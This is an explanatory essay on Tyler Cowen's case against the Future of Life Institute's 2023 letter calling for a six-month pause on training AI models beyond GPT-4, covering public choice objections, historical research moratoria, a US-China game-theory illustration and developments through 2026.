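# Marginal Revolution's case against the 2023 AI pause letter

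## The pause letter and the blog's response

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, two weeks earlier. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and many others attacked it for various reasons. One of its most active opponents was the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok. Cowen doubted that governments could run a temporary pause and then end it, that other countries would go along, and that the benefits of the extra months would outweigh the drawbacks.

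### What the letter asked for

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is about 600 words long. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first learned of the text when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

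The institute first argued that current systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task.) The institute then argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that nobody was planning for the results with the care the stakes required.

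The institute then asked four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? The institute held that such decisions do not belong to "unelected tech leaders".

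Propaganda and lost jobs are familiar kinds of harm. People in the field call replacement and loss of control existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted that the institute had combined the two kinds of harm, since they call for very different remedies. Mowshowitz was nevertheless confident that the institute had done so on purpose, and was on balance glad of the letter. Someone who gives no weight to extinction could still sign the letter, so even a successful argument against existential risk addresses only part of it.

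Because of these worries, the institute argued that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It said this confidence must be well justified and must grow with the size of a system's potential effects, which puts the burden of proof on developers. The institute also argued that the time had come for two measures that OpenAI had written might be important "at some point": getting independent review before training future systems and, for the most advanced efforts, limiting the growth of the computing power they used.

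The institute asked laboratories to pause only the training of new AI models more powerful than GPT-4. They could go on selling, studying and refining the models they had. The institute wanted more of some kinds of research, including alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

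During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal courts. The institute's footnote cites a much looser legal precedent, the OECD's AI principles, which require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

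Alongside the protocols the institute wanted developers and policymakers to speed up the building of what it called AI governance. The list is long for so short a letter:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking, to help tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
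- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions with the resources to handle the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a news report for Fortune, pointed out that the letter did not define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The institute partly addressed this in its FAQs two days later. It wrote that most researchers accept the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It stressed that very few organisations could train such systems; Mowshowitz put the number at four at most over the following six months. The institute also conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause was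 not meant to last until they were all in place. Its purpose was to get competing companies to coordinate and to gather political will for the governance measures.

As evidence that societies can pause a technology, the institute named four on which it said society had "hit pause": human cloning, modification of the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. In the FAQs it also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

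### Who signed, and when

The letter is dated 22 March 2023. The institute first circulated it under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early. By the night of 28 March it had more than 1,100 signatures, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), a notice on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The press began covering it the next morning. The early release also let pranksters add the names of people who had never signed, so the institute had to tighten its checks. On 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. Its website now lists 31,810 signatures.

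Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made the headlines. Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, carried more scientific weight. Other signers included Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, Connor Leahy of the AI laboratory Conjecture, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's DeepMind. Leahy said he did not agree with every line, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed although he thought the letter did not go far enough. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, declined to sign for that reason and called in Time magazine for far stronger measures.

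The opposition was just as mixed. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that only governments could make it work, and that it would be bad policy for them to do so. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected for nearly the opposite reasons. Kahn quoted both as saying the letter fed the hype about AI, and both thought it drew attention away from existing harms. Cowen's objections are much closer to Ng's.

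### Cowen, Tabarrok and Marginal Revolution

Cowen and Tabarrok, economics professors at George Mason University, have run Marginal Revolution since 2003. They post several times a day, and the blog is among the most widely read in economics. Very little of it is sustained argument. Posts from mid-March 2023 include abstracts of new research papers, lists of links, short book reviews, a long reflection on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, an excerpt from Cowen's Bloomberg column on the upsides of inflation, and a note by Tabarrok about a podcast on new cities. Cowen's posts on the pause fit this pattern. They are quick and allusive, and they often make a point by asking a question, so the reader sometimes has to work out the premise.

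The blog and the institute both considered AI momentous but disagreed on what to do about it. In March 2023, the week before the letter came out, a Marginal Revolution post titled "Baby AGI is Here" quoted the Microsoft paper's central claim, that GPT-4 attains a form of general intelligence, and commented, "They are correct." The institute cited the same paper for its first premise.

### The replies in order

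Cowen published his first piece, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, on Marginal Revolution on Monday 27 March, after the date printed on the letter but a day before the letter drew public notice. He was responding to the general case for fearing AI rather than to the letter, but the post belongs to this dispute because it considers whether to halt or slow AI. He argued that a long period of stability is ending whatever anyone does, and that America should "take the plunge" and go ahead, since nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a technology like AI. He called this attitude to forecasts radical agnosticism, and concluded from it that every specific scenario, including catastrophe, is improbable. He also supported constructive work on alignment, and wrote that he had paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

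Cowen responded directly in *The permanent pause?*, also on Marginal Revolution, within days of the letter's appearance and before the end of March. He argued that the signatories had no practicable plan and had ignored how governments actually behave, so a temporary measure might well become a lasting one. His argument draws on public choice, the economic study of how the incentives of voters, politicians and officials shape what governments do. He looked for some awareness of it in the letter and found none. He quoted the letter's list of governance measures and granted that few people oppose most of them, but he left out the sentences asking laboratories to pause voluntarily.

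On 3 April, Cowen (2023) brought the argument to a wider public in Bloomberg with *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*. He argued that a slowdown would achieve very little while politicising AI development, damaging American national security and possibly draining talent from some of the country's most innovative companies. This time he also considered the voluntary version of the pause, and thought that announcing it would be enough to bring in regulators and Congress.

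Later in April he excerpted the column on the blog as *The game theory of an AI pause*. In the excerpt he argues that the pause's supporters had not thought through its secondary effects, such as allied countries building their own models or small firms losing ground to large ones. Because the post is almost entirely text from the column, it is better to count three statements of Cowen's case than four.

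In a Marginal Revolution post in the second week of April 2023, built around a question to GPT-4, he asked why nobody had published a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is high. He urged the people most worried about that risk to write one.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in his review of the letter that Cowen "feels like the de facto opposition leader". The phrase refers as much to Cowen's energy as to his arguments. Cowen had been passing on every objection to the letter he could find, weak or strong, which annoyed Mowshowitz. The remark is little evidence of how many people Cowen persuaded, but it does suggest that a well-informed supporter of the pause regarded Cowen's case as the one to answer.

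### Tabarrok's position

The documented case against the letter is Cowen's and should not be read as the joint view of the blog's two authors. The closest thing to a statement from Tabarrok came secondhand about two months later, when Mowshowitz reported in *AI #13*, a late May 2023 issue of his newsletter, that Tabarrok wanted to "see that the AI baby is dangerous before we strangle it in its crib". The remark concerns slowing AI in general. Mowshowitz answered that by the time the danger is plain, the baby has probably left the crib, and that Tabarrok had not said what evidence would count and could be expected to arrive in time.

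One sentence is limited evidence, but it differs slightly from Cowen's position. Someone who wants to see the danger first accepts, at least in principle, that evidence could one day justify stopping. Cowen's radical agnosticism leaves less room for that, because he thinks nobody can trace the long-run effects well enough for any one forecast of disaster to stand out from the rest.

### After the letter

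No pause followed. An opinion piece that ArcaMax carried in 2026 noted that development had sped up instead and that, in its author's judgement, "nothing fundamentally broke". The Future of Life Institute has since asked for more than a six-month pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, with some 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that in September 2026 Cowen was still challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into forecasts that an investor could act on.

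## Whether a temporary pause could be run and ended

Cowen doubts that governments could run a pause and then end it. He sets out this doubt in fewer than 300 words of his own in *The permanent pause?*, his Marginal Revolution post on the letter.

### The public choice argument

Cowen took the letter's list of governance measures as a sign of how few practical alternatives the pause's supporters had, and he asked exactly how long the measures were supposed to take. He also asked whether regulation ever works that well, even in fields simpler than AI. If it does not, there is little reason to expect better from a new agency overseeing a technology that its own makers do not fully understand.

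Congress would have to pass the necessary laws. Cowen asked how well the signatories expected it to handle basic foreign policy, the next debt ceiling crisis or permitting reform (the effort to speed up approvals for new infrastructure), all of which are more familiar problems than AI. He also wondered, sarcastically, whether the country might end up with "a regulatory institution as good as the CDC". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, had sent out faulty Covid tests in early 2020, when testing mattered most.

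Finally, he recalled an old Washington saying that nothing in politics is so permanent as the temporary. He did not explain why, but public choice economists have a standard explanation. People blame officials for disasters they allow, but rarely for inventions that arrive late or never. A new agency also acquires a budget, and its staff and the companies that profit from its rules stand to lose if the pause ends.

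In his Bloomberg column, Cowen extended the argument to a voluntary pause. He expected the announcement alone to bring in regulators and Congress. He argued that nobody had said what proof would allow work to resume, and that the delay could go on indefinitely once politicians got involved and polarised the issue.

These arguments are more convincing about a legal moratorium than a voluntary one. If Congress struggles with routine business, there is as much reason to doubt that it would pass a moratorium as that it would repeal one on time. If the laboratories had agreed to stop voluntarily, a deadlocked Congress would have left them free to start again. That pause would have become permanent only if politicians had legislated or had frightened the laboratories so much that none dared to restart first.

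### A voluntary first step

Mowshowitz thought Cowen had applied a saying about government programmes to something that was not one. The few laboratories able to train a system beyond GPT-4 would first agree not to, and regulation would later build on that cooperation. Mowshowitz expected the six months themselves to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He thought the pause's value lay in showing that competitors could coordinate at all, so it did not yet matter whether a pause was a winning issue in American politics.

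Mowshowitz was also impatient with Cowen's demand for detail. In the column excerpt he posted on Marginal Revolution, Cowen had joked that the supporters might have made a stronger argument with more time to prepare, "say, another six months". Mowshowitz compared Cowen's demands to refusing to call for a ceasefire and a peace conference until the two sides have settled their future trade agreements. He also argued that if good institutions take years to build, that is no reason to delay starting.

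This is a fair defence of a short letter, but it leaves out the institute's fallback, a moratorium imposed by governments. Mowshowitz thought a pause was unlikely, and Ng thought only governments could make one work. A reader in March 2023 therefore had good reason to take the fallback seriously, and Cowen's objections apply to it in full. Mowshowitz accepted some of them, agreeing that regulation rarely turns out as its advocates want and that enforcing a pause by law would have very serious downsides, including entrenching the companies already ahead.

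Mowshowitz's biggest worry about the letter was the burden of proof it placed on developers. He judged this burden "not so far from a de facto ban" and heavier than the one American regulators already place on drugs or nuclear power, and he thought no new technology with wide social effects could ever meet it. He would have asked for certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, with public risk assessments before release.

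That concession weakens the letter more than his point about voluntary agreement strengthens it. Even if Congress had done nothing, laboratories that sincerely adopted the institute's standard could have been unable to restart.

### When work could resume

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, raised the same problem with more sympathy for the letter. He did not find extreme caution absurd, and wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. Two of his four questions for the signatories concerned the timetable. He asked why the pause should last six months, rather than six weeks or six years, and when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than continuing. Without an answer,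 he saw nothing to stop the precautionary principle from applying forever.

A friend who had signed the letter gave Aaronson one explanation for the six-month length. Academics had written papers on ChatGPT's safety that GPT-4 made obsolete a few months later, and they did not want the same thing to happen with GPT-5. Aaronson concluded drily that six months was just enough time to get papers into AI conferences. Mowshowitz found this far too cynical. He thought the letterested on six months because six weeks is too short to accomplish anything and nobody would agree to six years.

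Mowshowitz would end the pause once a set of robust checks had convinced him that systems were nowhere near posing an existential threat. Yudkowsky's followers, as Aaronson described them, would wait until people understood AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems would do nothing bad. Someone who had signed out of concern about propaganda or jobs would presumably have a different condition. The signatories could therefore agree to a pause without agreeing on when to end it, and Cowen was right that they had left this open.

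Alexis Hunt, a commenter on Aaronson's post, described how a pause might drag on without anyone intending it. If the deadline is too short, governments miss it and extend it, and then have no obvious reason to refuse another extension. Hunt would have chosen 18 months. Another commenter, Henry Kautz, called it wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to stay limited to six months or to language models.

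Later in 2023, Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed a debate about pausing AI among people who all considered it dangerous. He wrote that the organisers had not found any participant willing to argue for a simple six-month pause. Participants favoured a better-timed pause, a pause tied to new regulation, a total stop or no pause at all.

Alexander shared much of Cowen's opinion of regulators but drew a different conclusion. He argued that regulation usually prevents bad things but predictably prevents good things too. American medicines are mostly safe and fairly effective, but the cost of approval means that few new ones arrive. San Francisco's housing officials block almost all bad buildings, but they block almost all good ones as well. His third example, nuclear power, is overstated, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down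 in 1979 and plants begun earlier kept opening for years afterwards, but the general pattern is familiar. He thought this outcome would be depressing for a technology whose worst result is more spam, but that people should perhaps accept it for one that might destroy the world.

Cowen's evidence about regulators therefore cannot settle the question alone. Someone who expects AI to be mostly beneficial would see an agency that blocks too much as a failure, but it is a tolerable safeguard to someone who, like Alexander, puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Even Alexander did not want AI blocked forever, because he thought a future without it would probably be grim for other reasons. He doubted that a pause could last for decades, since training would eventually take so little computing power that it could be done on a laptop. But he would not rule it out, noting that people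 a century ago would not have expected California to make building houses nearly impossible.

### Halts that ended and halts that did not

The institute's best precedent is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, in which researchers combine genes from different species. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 asking researchers to stop until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. The conference met seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar in California, and a majority concluded that research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of the work, issued the guidelines in July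 1976. As Cowen's column would lead one to expect, politicians took an interest, but none of the legal controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators became law.

The scientists also found a way to proceed without proving that recombinant DNA was safe. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. Riskier experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could amend the rules with experience, and within a few years it was clear that the dangers were minimal.

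This is very close in form to the voluntary pause that Mowshowitz defended, but the circumstances were easier. Most of the researchers depended on a single public funder, which could withhold grants from anyone who broke the pause, whereas AI laboratories are companies competing for customers and investors. The biologists could also specify containment measures and test them, while the institute relied for the AI equivalent on protocols that nobody had written.

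In a much shorter example, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended ChatGPT in the country after a data breach on 31 March 2023, three days before Cowen's column appeared, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante's *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April, required OpenAI by the end of the month to publish a clear explanation of how it used personal data, ask users their age, stop citing contracts as its legal basis for training on users' data, and let people correct or delete false information about themselves or object to its use. OpenAI complied, and Fortune (2023) reported that the service was back on 28 April. The regulator let it resume before an age verification system was required, giving OpenAI until 30 September to install one.

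Italy's data protection agency, the Garante, ended its temporary halt to an OpenAI service after four weeks. But the halt covered a finished product in one country, and the agency was applying an existing law whose demands a company could meet one by one. There is no comparable list of requirements for the risk of losing control of civilisation. The legal dispute also lasted far longer than the suspension. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and that a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026.

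The American pause on gain-of-function research, one of the institute's own examples, gives Cowen much more support. The government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses on 17 October 2014 and resumed on 19 December 2017, when it issued a framework for reviewing such work (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The pause held up 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. It ended roughly as the institute would have wanted, with new rules in place, but it lasted more than six times as long as the six months the letter called for.

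On 5 May 2025, President Trump again stopped funding for gain-of-function research until the government had "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). A 2024 policy that research institutions had already prepared for was due to take effect the next day. Trump gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. They missed the deadline, and the White House office responsible gave Reason (2025) no comment. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

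The new government-wide policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that research that might fall under the definition remains suspended until agencies have issued guidance and set up a review board. Part of a temporary measure thus became permanent, and the rest could not end until the new board existed.

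The government's pause on virus research is the nearest match to a government moratorium on AI. Officials were trying to prevent a catastrophe, struggled to define what they were stopping, and took far longer than planned to write the rules for restarting. An AI moratorium would be harder still, because the government paused virus research by withholding its own money, while AI laboratories run largely on private money. The government acknowledges in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping all such virus research would take new legislation. An AI moratorium would need a statute from the beginning, and Congress would probably have to act again to lift it.

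Some halts have not ended. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the debate that Alexander reviewed, cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany adopted a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out. Most of the institute's own examples have not ended either. Many countries still ban human cloning and modification of the human germline, and are not expected to lift those bans soon. These cases show that societies can halt a technology, but they offer no evidence that the halt can be temporary.

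There are few cases, and the people arguing about the letter chose several of them. Still, unlike with the pause letter, everyone knew early on how the two short halts would end, because one had a scheduled conference and the other had a checklist.

### The politics since 2023

The laboratories did not pause in 2023, so nobody learned what would have followed an announcement. The closest equivalent came on 12 September 2026, when, within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the slowdown a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, quit and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

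Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the profit motive and Trump's opposition stood in the way. The executives' proposals for a slowdown therefore relied on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation. Mowshowitz had hoped that the laboratories would act first and the politicians later, but three years on, even executives who wanted to slow down were not proposing to do it without the government.

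Eleven days after the executives' statements, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

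The bill is a good illustration of Cowen's worry that politicians would prolong a pause. The pause would last until a department that does not exist had finished its work, and the gain-of-function record suggests that this could take years. But the bill is also evidence of how hard such a pause is to start. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump was also against a pause, and had told the United Nations the day before that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

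The issue has become political, but it doesn't divide neatly by party. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors are leading progressives who see it as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates. But a week earlier, Sanders had attended an AI conference alongside Republicans including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence, praised them for taking it seriously but declined to endorse the ban, and its chief executive called for "a more measured approach". Casar had no interest in a voluntary first step, telling reporters that no other industry works by letting companies make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk.

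## Whether rivals and allies would go along

If American laboratories paused and everyone else carried on, the world might be no safer and the United States would be weaker. Cowen thought this likely for several independent reasons.

### Cowen's claims

Cowen began from the view that American leadership in AI is good for American security. In his 27 March post on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that AI might extend American hegemony "just a bit more", which he considered critically important. A week later, he wrote in Bloomberg that a slowdown would damage national security. Both statements assume that Chinese firms might not pause. If they did not, Americans who waited would get what he called a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no case for that.

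Cowen did not explain the phrase. It could mean that the Chinese government would control the most powerful systems, or that those systems would have absorbed Chinese values. The difference matters because he later gave good reasons to doubt that Chinese systems would have very different values.

He also thought that no international agreement was possible, given that countries could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

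In a column excerpted on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen asked what Israel or Japan might do if the United States, their most important ally, stopped work on AI. They might build their own models, and GPT-like systems would then spread to more countries, which he thought was exactly what the pause's supporters wanted to avoid.

This is a weak objection to a six-month pause. The letter would have let laboratories keep selling their existing models, so Israel and Japan would have kept their access to GPT-4. It would also have let anyone train a model up to GPT-4's level, which very few organisations could exceed at the time. The objection is stronger against a pause of several years, which would give allies time to build their own laboratories and hire researchers who no longer had work in America. It therefore depends on Cowen's other prediction, that the pause would last beyond six months.

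### A small illustration

Cowen titled the excerpt "The game theory of an AI pause", but it contains no model. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. The United States and China each choose once whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. A country that races gains 2 points from faster progress. If it races alone, it gains another 2 from its lead, and the country that paused loses 2. If at least one country races, both also lose some points for the risk that AI escapes human control. If both pause, both score 0.

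Suppose first that the shared danger costs each country 1 point. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, −3 | 1, 1 |

Racing gives the United States a higher payoff whatever China does (3 rather than 0 if China pauses, and 1 rather than −3 if China races). The same is true for China. Both countries also do better when both race than when both pause, so they have no reason to negotiate a joint pause. Cowen probably saw the situation in roughly this way, since he expected the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad.

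Now suppose that the danger costs each country 5 points and nothing else changes.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **US races** | −1, −7 | −3, −3 |

Each country now prefers to pause if the other does, because 0 is better than −1. But it still prefers to race if the other races, because −3 is better than −7. With these numbers, a country should pause only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will, so a reliable way to check whether the other is pausing would be very valuable.

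If the danger subtracts 3 points, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both get −1 if they race and would get 0 if they paused together. An enforceable treaty would help them, but promises would not.

A reader moves from the first table to the second by deciding that the danger exceeds 4 points, the combined value of faster progress and a lead in this example. A reader who already puts the danger at 3 could also make that move by deciding that a lead is worth nothing, without becoming more worried about AI.

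However, Chinese leaders would have to reach the same conclusion. If Americans put the danger at 5 and the Chinese government puts it at 1, China will race, and America's best response is to race too. So even if Cowen is wrong about the danger, he could still be right that America should not stop alone.

Two simplifications in the tables favour Cowen. First, the danger is the same whether one country races or both do, but in early 2023 a pause by the leading American laboratories alone might have removed much of it. Second, each country chooses only once. In practice, either could have resumed training if it found that the other had not stopped, so a short pause is less risky than it appears in the tables.

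### How much a lead is worth

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander disputed the value of a lead in AI. He argued that Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but neither electricity nor cars changed the overall balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind would still have AI, though somewhat worse.

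He made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. But then nobody would have time to test and correct the system before it reached the next level of ability, and alignment would matter more than anything else. He accused people who oppose a delay of inconsistency, because they treat AI as too ordinary for alignment to be urgent but too important for America to lose a race. In the illustration, anyone who assigns a lead such a high value should also assign a higher value to the danger.

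This leaves out a middle case, in which AI never takes off but still matters greatly in war. Alexander allowed that it might tip the balance of "a badly timed war". Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch built their case in *AI Race* on that possibility. They distinguished a definite race, which has a finish line and a permanent winner, from an indefinite one, in which the competitors must keep up at all times. Their example of an indefinite race was the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. They thought AI was similar, so even a brief Chinese advantage could be dangerous. If Xi Jinping, China's leader, believed the advantage would soon disappear, he might move against Taiwan while he had it.

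Their own historical example also supports the opposite worry. They cite Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they expected their position to get worse. By the same logic, a China that expected to fall ever further behind in AI could feel just as much pressure to act early. Their argument still shows that the military balance matters even without a takeoff, so a lead has some value, but it does not establish how much.

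### Whether China was racing

The journalist Robert Wright gave two replies to people who cited China as a reason not to pause. He began, in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, with a point from Ezra Klein's New York Times column about China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI. Klein had called the rules "much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe is imagining" and doubted that America was in a race with China at all. Wright thought the caution made sense for an authoritarian government, since AI could help small groups organise dissent or overwhelm online censors.

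He admitted that the same insecurity would lead the government to push ahead with AI for social control, especially in its own laboratories. He also admitted that the rules might be meant more to keep research under central control than to slow it, but he still expected central control to slow research in practice.

The draft rules are weak evidence that China would have joined a pause. They dealt mainly with services offered to the public, while the letter was about training. The final version, in force from August 2023, was milder and exempted systems that companies developed without offering them to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore obey the rules and still train a system more powerful than GPT-4. Klein's point does, however, count against the assumption that the Chinese government would accept any risk to get ahead.

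Wright's other reply does not depend on what China does. He thought America was unlikely to lose to China through invasion or economic strangulation. He found it much more plausible that armies of bots, worsening polarisation and sudden unemployment would throw American society into chaos while China watched and learned from its mistakes. In the illustration, such chaos would reduce or even reverse the 2 points that a country gains from faster progress. Wright did not show that such chaos was likely, and nothing on that scale has happened since. But he did show that falling behind China is only one way AI could weaken the United States.

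### Aschenbrenner's alternative

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, accepted much more of Cowen's argument. The two had debated at a conference of Cowen's grant programme, and Aschenbrenner wrote that Cowen had complained that earlier critics did not address China. Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, posted on 6 April 2023, answered that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever made and that the United States had to build it before China did.

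He thought the same comparison with weapons showed the need for reliable control. False alarms had nearly started a nuclear war during the Cold War, and he did not want to run that risk again with a more powerful technology that its makers could not yet control. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next 20 years.

His answer was a crash programme for alignment modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly. It would involve the world's best researchers and billions of dollars, possibly from private sources. Meanwhile, the laboratories would let independent auditors test their models, and would not release any model capable of catastrophic damage until it passed safety checks.

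This barely challenges Cowen's view of China, and it doesn't support the letter either. Aschenbrenner thought that America had only a limited lead and should not use it up by pausing over models that were not yet dangerous, although he could imagine a pause becoming necessary later. He disagreed with Cowen's advice to "take the plunge". Since Cowen already supported work on alignment, they differed on this point mainly about scale and urgency.

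The plan works only if the research succeeds in time. If it does not, a government that has promised to beat China will be under heavy pressure to use a system it cannot control.

### The American lead, then and now

Aschenbrenner called the American lead in April 2023 healthy but warned that it could change quickly. Prasad and Welch cited reports that Chinese engineers had already surpassed GPT-4. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the American lead that remained years later. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one or two years. He thought China had accepted this for the time being and was trying to win by using slightly worse models in factories, drones and robots.

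In February 2026 Cowen estimated that China was about a year behind in AI, though ahead in energy. Two months later the columnist Sebastian Mallaby said Chinese models were only months behind and might be ahead in industrial uses, according to Newser's *Op-Ed*. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

A six-month American pause would have used up a quarter to half of a lead of one or two years, and might use up all of a lead measured in months. On this point, Cowen's objection to pausing alone is stronger now than when he made it.

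Alexander has also described how a country could use a lead to slow down safely. If the West were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly less than two years to work on safety and still finish first, without China's agreement. But Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that nobody may know how large the lead is or when AI is about to become dangerous. The idea does not support a pause in March 2023, and as the gap closes, the West has less time to pause.

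Export controls can protect a lead without anyone training models faster. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed sales of better chips to China.

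By comparison, he estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would raise the cost of training by 1–2%, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. The comparison is a good argument against people who cite China to oppose modest safety laws but support chip sales. It does not help the pause letter, because those laws required companies to test and disclose, while the letter would have stopped their largest training runs.

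In an April 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), Cowen thought the controls were worth trying, though he was unsure they would work. In February 2026 he told the former White House officials Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer that he had favoured the controls from the start and would keep them, but that their value "inevitably decays" (Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI With a Western Soul*). Mallaby would trade them for a joint strategy with China to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

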